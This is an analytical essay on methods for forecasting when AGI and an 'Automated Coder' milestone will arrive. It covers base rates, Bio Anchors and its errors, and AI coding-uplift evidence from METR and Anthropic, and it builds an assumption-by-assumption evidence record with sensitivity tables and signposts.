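The rule effectively adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a success and one with a failure. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so after 70 years without success, the chance for next year is 1 in 72, or about 1.4%. The chance over the next ten years is 10 in 81, or about 12%.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) showed how badly this rule would have worked when AI research began. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, but ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice, since it becomes 99% if each attempt lasts a month instead of a year.

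After 70 years without success, it hardly matters whether an attempt is a year or a month, because counting in months still gives about a 1.4% chance for the next year. The starting date matters much more. Someone who thought serious work on AGI began only in 2016 would count ten failed years and get 8.3%.

The rule also leaves out everything people know about AI. It would give the same 1.4% to a field that had made no progress in 70 years. It also can't distinguish easy milestones from hard ones. An AI that can do all of a company's programming should arrive no later than one that can do every job, but the rule would give them the same probability if researchers had been seeking both since 1956.

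### Comparable technologies

Davidson kept the idea of counting failures but replaced Laplace's 50% starting point with something more realistic. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, then after n failures:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

The smaller v is, the faster failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and v to 1. Davidson also favoured a v of about 1, but his central value for N was 300. At the end of 2020, after 64 years of failure, these values gave a chance of 1 in 364 for the next year and about 4% by the end of 2036.

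To choose N, Davidson looked at reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question.

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first-year chance | How informative Davidson considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000, with estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
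| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

Davidson had the best data for mathematical conjectures, since researchers had counted how long they stay unsolved, but this class was the least like AGI. For the most relevant class, he listed 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list omits failures, he used a lower chance for his cautious estimate. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

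The calculation also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he measured attempts by growth in the total work done by AI researchers instead of by calendar years, and to 15% when he measured them by growth in the computation used to train the largest models. Both were growing fast, so many more attempts would fit into the 16 years to 2036. His overall estimate, a weighted average of these approaches, was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

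Even people who reject his numbers can use his conclusion that past failure is weak evidence that AGI is far off. With a starting chance of 1 in 300 per year, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364. On this method, someone who gives AGI a very low probability must have expected from the start that it would take centuries.

The main weakness is that the method deliberately ignores how close AI is to the milestone and how fast it is improving. Davidson meant the result as a prior, to be combined with other evidence. For example, if AI's recent progress were ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, Bayes' rule would raise the 8% prior to 47%.

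Different reference classes can also support opposite forecasts. Suppose the milestone is a large effect of AI on the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that sector-wide productivity gains appeared two to four decades after American factories began adopting electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Forecasters will probably choose between factories and software based on how fast they already expect change to be.

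### Trends

Trend extrapolation uses the evidence about progress that reference classes leave out. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They also describe scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it, which have held across several orders of magnitude.

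Extrapolation has worked fairly well in nearby fields. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. But its success is partly misleading as a base rate, because chip companies used it as a shared target.

We can't tell from a trend when a breakthrough or a plateau will end it, and small differences in pace can soon shift the forecast date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues estimated that AI agents would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s if the time horizon kept doubling every seven months. At the faster recent pace, agents might manage them in late 2026 or early 2027.

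### Finding a base rate for each assumption

Forecasters can score many of the assumptions behind an AGI forecast before they can score the forecast itself. For example, they can check an assumption about next year's spending on chips once that year is over, even if AGI is decades away. They can then use past results to judge how far to trust similar assumptions.

Laplace's rule is more useful for the trend in time horizons than for the milestone. According to Second Thoughts, the 50% time horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). That is a little over ten doublings. If we count each doubling as one chance for the trend to break, and it survived ten, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that it breaks at the next doubling and an 11 in 15 (73%) chance that it survives the next four.

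These figures are only a starting point. The doublings weren't independent, because they had common causes such as rising investment, and the forecaster has to decide how slow a doubling must be to count as a break. But forecasters can check the figures against the next doubling within months, whereas the 1.4% for AGI may go untested for years.

Short-term questions also show which way forecasters tend to err. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress. On a mathematics test, the actual score was near the top of the range they had thought possible. The AI experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Those misses were a reason to widen the next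 forecast towards faster progress, though skill on short-term questions doesn't guarantee skill on long-term ones.

Sarma and colleagues also rate the robustness of the signals behind AI forecasts. They rate trends in computation and investment high, the continuation of scaling laws medium, and specific dates low. The ratings reflect consistency and independence, not proven accuracy, but they suggest that parts of a forecast can deserve more trust than its date.

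### The Bio Anchors forecast

The fullest example of such a check concerns Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who was then working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research. It estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra split the problem into how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford that much.

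Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that a certain amount is enough. That amount depends on what is counted, so she used six versions, or "biological anchors". Some started from the computing power of one brain. The largest counted the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then took a weighted average of the six.

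To answer the question about cost, Cotra projected spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so forecasters often use effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson extended the model to include the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before it reached AGI. His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, growing investment and help from AI would close that gap in about three years. The extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

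In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared both forecasts with later data, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Most of the assumptions had held up well.

| Assumption | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | Rapid growth | About right |
| Price of computation | Steady fall | About right |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Runs grew longer, which added computation |
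| Algorithmic progress | 30% a year | About 200% a year |
| Type of progress | Smooth gains from more effective compute | Mostly right so far |
| Computation needed for AGI | Weighted average of the anchors | Still unknown |

Together, the measured trends multiplied effective compute by about 10.7 each year. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6. A simple calculation can show how much each error matters if we assume that effective compute grows at a constant rate and has to increase a trillionfold, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to AGI that Astral Codex Ten describes.

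| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6x | 22 |
| Computation corrected | 4.6x | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3x | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 12 |

Correcting only the algorithms removes most of the ten-year error. The real models are more complicated, partly because they allow growth to slow, so these figures show only the relative size of the errors.

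Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 model halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the many skills a transformative AI would need.

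Cotra's reasoning was plausible, but later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. If she had used 68% unchanged, the simple calculation would give 18 years instead of 22, so her adjustment added about four years. Relying on image recognition added about five more.

She had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. In an evidence record, the row for algorithmic progress would have listed one main source, its poor relevance and a large effect on the date, which together should have made it a priority for more research.

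She would not have learned from it which way to change the number. In March 2022 the researcher Matthew Barnett criticised Bio Anchors for the opposite reason. According to Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, he doubted that hardware and algorithms would keep improving quickly for many decades.

More forecasters could have tested these inputs early. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a tournament. One tournament question was about the price of computing power at the end of 2024, so the answers to it could be checked nearly 30 years before Cotra's median date.

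### Choosing a culprit with hindsight

Astral Codex Ten concludes that a single bad estimate ruined an otherwise good forecast, since Davidson's model gives 2030 with the measured growth rates. But Crox also cut Davidson's estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation by a factor of about 5,000, because he judged that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

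| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None, using the settings of its interactive version | 2040 |
| Measured growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower estimate of the computation needed | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is an average over more and less aggressive scenarios that include both changes. The measured growth rates moved the date by five or six years, while the judgement about automation moved it by eight. Nobody had measured that 2.5% directly, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. So the error about algorithmic progress explains only part of the change.

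AGI has not arrived, so Cotra's date cannot yet be checked against the outcome. Astral Codex Ten treats the 2050s as wrong because informed people now expect AGI much sooner. If those people are mistaken, Cotra's date could still be roughly right, because an error in the estimate of the computation needed could cancel the error in algorithmic progress. Checking an assumption against data can show that it was false, but not that it made the final date wrong.

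Hindsight also makes it easy to remember the critics who were right, but with so many objections, at least one was likely to look good later. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned the weak evidence on algorithms in 2022, but only as an aside. His main objection, that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing, has mattered little so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a completely new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant, but none had by early 2026.

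Correcting one input in advance might not have helped. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress and got a date that seemed absurdly early, she might have raised her estimate of the computation needed. However, she knew of only two papers that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, so she had little opportunity to pick a convenient one. She also identified the weakness in 2020, before anyone knew that it would matter.

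In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky instead defends the method as useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive, not for picking a year. That is a reasonable use of such an uncertain model, but the limits were also too narrow. Astral Codex Ten reports that Bio Anchors gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as today's median forecasts predict.

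Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had suggested in 2022 that one reason was the model's use of single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges that could change over time. Forecasters can avoid both this mistake and much of the hindsight problem by writing down, before the data arrive, a range for every assumption and the date that each end of the range would give. In the simple calculation, a range of 1.3x to 3x for yearly algorithmic progress would have given a range of 22 to 13 years.

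## What does the record look like for one AI milestone?

The AI Futures Project has not published an evidence record for the Automated Coder, so the record below is a constructed example. It covers the simple uplift model that Lifland and colleagues published on 16 August 2026 and leaves out everything after that date, including the earlier forecast dates that the AI Futures Project adopted in November.

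The calculation uses Kokotajlo's medians: an uplift of 2x today, 20x at the milestone, and five months for the excess over 1x to double. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. For his overall forecast of November 2027, Kokotajlo followed the group's full model, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding. The record covers only the simpler calculation.

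### Uplift today: 2x

The lowest measurements come from two experiments by METR (2026). In both, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 0.84x. The formula can't use 0.84x as a starting value, because the excess over 1x is negative and doubling it makes it more negative.

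AI tools have improved so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest. But it led the AI Futures Project, which had not seen it when it published AI 2027, to lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025. An author said the group's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

METR began the second experiment in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, the ten returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time, and the 47 new ones in 4% less. Forecasters quote these results as speedups of 1.2x and 1.04x, which are separate estimates for the two groups, not the ends of one range. The confidence intervals are wide, from 0.92x to 1.61x for the returning developers and from 0.92x to 1.18x for the new ones, and both include 1x, or no speedup.

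METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people who disliked working without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

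It is hard to say how much uplift these problems concealed. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten most, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The true speedup could be 2x only if the missing tasks were very different from the ones developers submitted. Some of the missing tasks do seem to have been very different, since one developer avoided 20-hour tasks.

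The highest figure comes from Anthropic, whose AI tools many of these developers used. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated they were about 4x as productive as they would be without AI. This is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a median of about 4x from a March poll of 130 research staff. METR says the system card's survey also polled 130 people, so the two figures probably come from the same poll and should share one entry.

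Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what the 4x means, since Anthropic did not publish the wording of the question it asked staff. Staff may have estimated how much longer their present work would take without AI, but some of that work is only worth doing because it takes little effort with AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, would instead ask how much faster people would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. In April 2026, his rough guess was 1.55x for all the staff's work and 1.75x for research engineering. He also gave the AI Futures Project a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour overall, and Kokotajlo presumed that the figure for coding alone would be higher.

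METR (2026) also found a difference between speed and value when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question's wording. Even these estimates may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated its value. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier experiments, reported the smallest gains.

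Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from code output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a researcher spends half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total uplift under a standard economic model is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5x to allow for AI speeding up routine code more than important code.

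Part of the eightfold rise in code may be padding, since developers in METR's 2025 experiment added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also use AI to write code for things they wouldn't have bothered to make before, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa thinks these effects are unlikely to bring the true figure below 2x, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

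The entry should specify whether it means the uplift to coding alone or to the whole job. In Kwa's simplest model, the uplift to the whole job is 2.83x, while coding itself has become eight times as fast. Starting from 8x would move the Automated Coder to March 2027, although the 20x threshold would then need to rise as well.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in a later document, in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Research also depends on computation for experiments. Greenblatt estimates that, with computation unchanged, the speed of research rises with the 0.55 power of labour uplift. A 4x uplift would then make research 2.1 times as fast, and a 2x uplift 1.5 times as fast. The August statement is therefore mild evidence against a literal 4x labour uplift, but it doesn't distinguish 1.5x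 from 3x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a reasonable compromise, but no experiment has measured it.

### Doubling time: five months

Kokotajlo's main evidence for the doubling time was a pair of Anthropic staff surveys, which put uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026. The uplift above 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or about two months per doubling. However, Mythos Preview was much more capable than expected from the long-term trend in Anthropic's models, so the AI Futures Project calculated when the trend would have reached that level. This spread the same growth over about a year and gave a doubling time of 3.5 months.

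The earlier survey is a weak starting point. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, seven researchers each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work, and six of them estimated gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 100%. The median is 25%, or 1.25x. The AI Futures Project says the survey drew its participants from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but the system card doesn't mention this.

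The comparison also mixes a median with a geometric mean. The geometric mean of the six answers is 1.35x, and starting from that lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 months to four. A larger Anthropic survey of 132 engineers and researchers provides another possible starting point. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) puts their average reported gain at 50%, up from 20% a year earlier. Starting from 1.5x would give a doubling time of about 4.9 months, but the rise from 20% to 50% in a year implies 9.1 months.

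Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower than the surveys implied. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt put the engineering speedup at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x by April, which implies 5.1 months per doubling. This supports Kokotajlo's figure but isn't independent confirmation, because Kokotajlo had already taken Greenblatt's opinion into account.

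METR's survey points to slower growth. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3x as valuable in March 2025 and 2x as valuable in March 2026, so the gain over 1x doubled about every 6.9 months. This estimate depends on people's memories of a year earlier, when the tools were very different.

Anthropic's code output suggests that the rapid growth between the surveys may have come from one unusually good model. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, when staff began using Mythos Preview, and then to 8 times. Taking square roots, as Kwa does, gives researcher uplifts of 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. The part of the uplift above 1x doubled every 3.6 months over both steps, but only about every eight months over the second step, or every six if the last figure covers only the first half of its quarter. A forecaster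 who fits a line through the whole period could mistake the jump from one model for a steady trend.

### Uplift at the milestone: 20x

Nobody can measure the uplift of an Automated Coder before one exists. Kokotajlo chose a figure below the full model's 32x because that model didn't account for using AI on coding tasks that people do more efficiently.

Simple arithmetic gives the number some support. Engineers doing a fixed set of tasks one after another can reach 20x only if the tasks AI doesn't help with took up no more than 5% of their original working time. AI would therefore have to do or greatly speed up nearly everything. Staff opinion is also consistent with a threshold well above today's uplift. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after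 three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post objected that no speedup is enough to show that a company could do without its programmers. If a single essential task still needs a person, the AI produces nothing on its own, however much faster it makes people. The objection is serious because uplift measures people and AI working together, while an Automated Coder is defined as working without human engineers, so a company with an uplift of 50x might still refuse to give up its engineers.

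### Three assumptions outside the formula

The August post mentions three further assumptions, but none of them has a number in the formula.

**Growth stays exponential.** The group considers steady exponential growth a reasonable default for many measures of AI progress. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the next model to advance its frontier, gives this some support. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, which suggests one jump followed by a return to the previous pace. In the AI Futures Project's model, a steady rise in the index corresponds to roughly exponential growth in uplift, at least until the milestone is near.

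METR's respondents expected slower growth. Their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x, up from 2x a year earlier. At that pace, the excess over 1x would take 20.5 months to double, and the Automated Coder would arrive in November 2033. However, they were forecasting their own productivity, and many were academics or students who didn't work at AI companies.

Growth could also speed up if AI helps to build better AI. Greenblatt estimated that a true labour uplift of 4x would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, compared with 1.15 to 1.2 times in April. That alone would cut a five-month doubling time to about three and a half months. Halstead suggested that growth could instead slow down, because AI's technical skill may improve faster than its judgement and its reliability in doing what people want, and those weaknesses would then increasingly limit its usefulness.

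**Survey bias stays constant.** Kokotajlo accepted that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that their surveys still give the right doubling time unless the bias has been growing. This is true only if staff exaggerate the excess over 1x by the same factor each time. If they add the same number of percentage points each time, the calculated doubling time will be wrong. In METR's 2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 points. Subtracting 40 points from the 1.25x of September 2025 leaves 0.85x, which is below 1x, so the formula can't produce a doubling time.

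Staff reported 4x uplift in April 2026, but Kokotajlo put it at only 2x four months later. His inputs therefore imply that staff exaggerated the excess over 1x at least threefold. If the earlier survey was accurate, the true excess grew from 0.25 to 1 over the same trend-adjusted year, which is two doublings of 6.3 months each.

The bias can also be expected to grow as AI improves, because people take on more of the work that AI speeds up, and their estimates of how long their current work would take without it rise. Greenblatt thought that work might already take 3x to 20x as long without AI, when he put the engineering speedup at 1.6x. Reported gains already varied widely before Mythos Preview. A comment under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which estimates ranged from 30%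 to 700%. METR knew of only one study that had both surveyed and timed the same people, its own from 2025, so nobody could tell whether the bias had changed.

**The group's forecasts assume that nobody slows development on purpose.** A deliberate pause therefore wouldn't prove a forecast wrong, but it would make the date much less useful to someone planning for when the Automated Coder actually arrives.

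In August 2026 there was little sign of a slowdown. Kwa reported that the computation available for AI was tripling every year. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intended to use only internally. Keeping a model from the public need not delay the milestone, because the milestone concerns AI used inside a company.

Calls for a slowdown were becoming more common. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the world needs a plan for slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project published proposals for pacing AI development in July and August. These calls are only weak evidence against the assumption, because people might make such proposals whether or not governments were likely to adopt them.

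### The completed record

Every entry below is dated 16 August 2026, and the next review would be on 16 November. Kokotajlo would be the natural owner of each row, since the inputs are his. The ratings are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably change several of them.

| Assumption | Finding | Type | Source | Quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift today is 2x | METR's survey: 1.4x to 2x in value | Supporting | Good | Poor | Fair |
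| | Greenblatt: 1.7x for AI research labour | Supporting | Good | Fair | Good |
| | METR's February study: 1.04x and 1.2x | Contrary (too high) | Good | Poor | Fair |
| | Anthropic's staff survey: 4x | Contrary (too low) | Fair | Poor | Good |
| | Kwa: eight times the code may mean 2.5x for the whole job | Alternative | Good | Fair | Good |
| | METR's 2025 study: 0.84x | History | Good | Good | Poor |
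| Excess doubles every 5 months | Greenblatt: 1.4x to 1.6x, or 5.1 months | Supporting | Good | Fair | Good |
| | Anthropic's two staff surveys: 3.5 months | Contrary (too long) | Fair | Poor | Good |
| | METR's survey: 6.9 months | Contrary (too short) | Good | Poor | Fair |
| | Anthropic's survey of 132 staff: 9.1 months | Contrary (too short) | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| | Code output jumped with one model, then grew more slowly | Alternative | Fair | Fair | Good |
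| Uplift at the milestone is 20x | Full model gives 32x, which Kokotajlo lowered | Supporting | Good | Poor | Good |
| | No measurement either way | Contrary | – | – | – |
| | AI may speed people up greatly and still need them | Alternative | Unknown | Good | Good |
| Growth stays exponential | Anthropic: Mythos 5 showed no further acceleration | Supporting | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| | METR's respondents expected 2.5x by March 2027 | Contrary | Good | Poor | Fair |
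| | AI may speed up research, or poor reliability may hold it back | Alternative | Good | Fair | Good |
| Survey bias stays constant | None found | Supporting | – | – | – |
| | People take on more work that AI makes cheap | Contrary | Good | Fair | Good |
| | Different numbers and kinds of staff answered each survey | Alternative | Fair | Good | Good |
| Nobody slows development on purpose | Computation was tripling every year | Supporting | Good | Fair | Fair |
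| | Anthropic and the AI Futures Project discussed ways to slow down | Contrary | Good | Good | Poor |
| | Anthropic kept a model internal without stopping work on it | Alternative | Fair | Fair | Fair |

The objection to the 20x threshold came from an unknown reader, but its quality is good because anyone can check the argument. The METR survey appears in three rows, so a weakness such as its 2% response rate to emails affects three assumptions. Several entries are also based on Greenblatt's opinions.

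### Testing one assumption at a time

The "effect if false" entries come from changing one assumption and leaving the rest at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Assumption | Value tested | Months to the milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medians unchanged | – | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today | 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| | 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| | 9.1 months | 39 | November 2029 |
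| Uplift at the milestone | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| | 100x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Exponential growth | Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | 15 | November 2027 |
| | Each doubling 50% longer than the last | 47 | July 2030 |
| Constant survey bias | Only the later survey exaggerated, so doubling takes 6.3 months | 27 | November 2028 |
| No deliberate slowdown | A one-year pause before the milestone | 33 | May 2029 |

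The forecast depends most on the assumption that growth stays exponential. Changing it produces the widest range of dates in the table, and METR's respondents implied a date more than three years beyond the end of that range. The length of the first doubling matters second most. Each month added to it delays the milestone by more than four months, because the delay repeats at each doubling. Halving today's excess adds only one doubling, or five months. A fivefold error in the 20x threshold would delay the milestone by just a year, unless the reader's objection is right and no threshold is high enough.

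These tests understate the uncertainty because some assumptions could fail together. Staff surveys inform the estimates of both today's uplift and its growth, so a forecaster who stopped trusting the surveys might have to change both. The forecast date for the milestone is August 2031 with an uplift of 1.2x today and a doubling time of 9.1 months, and May 2027 with 4x and 3.5 months.

Evidence about uplift today can also shift a forecaster's estimate more than it shifts the formula's result. In April, Greenblatt's median for the Automated Coder was four years away, and he said that learning of a genuine 4x uplift might shorten that to 1.3 years. The same change moves the result of Kokotajlo's calculation by only eight months. Greenblatt would treat the 4x uplift as evidence that AI was much closer to the milestone in general, whereas the formula changes only the starting point.

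### A signpost for each assumption

In comments on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one of them said that a solid trend in coding uplift would be a much better basis for forecasting than the trend in time horizons. The August model used uplift before such a trend existed. Most of the signposts below would help establish one.

| Assumption | Signpost |
|---|---|
| Uplift today is 2x | By February 2027, an experiment using the tools of August 2026, in which few people hold back tasks, finds less than 1.5x or more than 3x |
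| Excess doubles every 5 months | METR repeats its survey in March 2027 and the median value uplift is below 4x |
| Uplift at the milestone is 20x | A leading company completes a month of ordinary programming without human engineers at an uplift below 20x, or passes 20x and still can't do without them |
| Growth stays exponential | The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is below 165 or above 172 in mid-February 2027 |
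| Survey bias stays constant | Two studies, a year apart, survey and time the same developers, and the second finds a clearly different degree of exaggeration |
| Nobody slows development on purpose | A government or leading company puts a limit on AI training or research into effect; a proposal doesn't count |

The second signpost compares answers to the same question, so a constant exaggeration of the excess over 1x would cancel out. METR's median was 2x in March 2026. If the excess doubled every five months, the median would be 6.3x a year later, while the respondents expected 2.5x. A result below 4x would mean that the excess took more than seven and a half months to double.

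The index limits are based on the AI Futures Project's August figures, a leading score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. At that rate, the score would be about 168.5 in mid-February. A score outside the limits would show that capability had departed from its trend, but not that uplift had, so the forecaster would still need new measurements of uplift before changing the doubling time.

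## What should be recorded when a finding can be read in two ways?

The August record for the Automated Coder was due for review on 16 November 2026. Eleven days earlier, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because it was using AI to do the research. METR also listed several other explanations for its results, and it couldn't publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. Someone who already expects an early date could record the finding as strong evidence without noting either limitation.

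When a finding has more than one plausible reading, the forecaster should enter it once and list the rival readings underneath as alternative evidence, each with an observation that would help show whether it is right.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training computation and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and counts of staff and code. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff at Anthropic. thezvi quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

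METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, in the Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

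Those three models affect an entry in the August record that lists Mythos 5's score as a sign that progress had returned to its previous pace after one jump. As thezvi points out, this interpretation fits the public models but not the internal ones.

METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it also allows for doubts about the index. The two estimates should share an entry because METR based its judgement partly on the index.

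METR guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from AI, an estimate Infobae describes as very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and without that contribution Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. The estimate doesn't include all the help Anthropic gets from AI, because its staff were already using some AI in the earlier period.

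The milestone date depends heavily on whether the acceleration lasts. Kokotajlo's August calculation needed 4.25 doublings of five months each, which gave May 2028. If coding uplift grows in step with the index and five months describes the old pace, doubling the pace would cut each doubling to two and a half months and bring the date forward to July 2027. The date would be December 2027 at 1.3x and March 2027 at 3x. If the acceleration was temporary and is already over, the date would stay near May 2028. These dates are rough because the five-month figure was a compromise.

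### What else could explain the results

Anthropic may have sped up for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. Anthropic's measurements fit this. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. To count as leading a task, Claude has to do most of it from a general instruction, with people overseeing. So the acceleration began months before Claude led much of the work. Claude could still have helped a great deal as an assistant, and Anthropic told METR that most of the speedup happens this way.

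The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score from any developer on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. AI could do far less research then. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also links these models to strong acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

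The faster pace of 2024 continued for about two years, so a steady pace at Anthropic through 2027 wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. A pace that kept rising as Claude took over more of the research would be stronger evidence. An experiment in which Anthropic chose some research teams at random to work without AI for a month would be better still, although METR had trouble recruiting people willing to work without AI for its trials.

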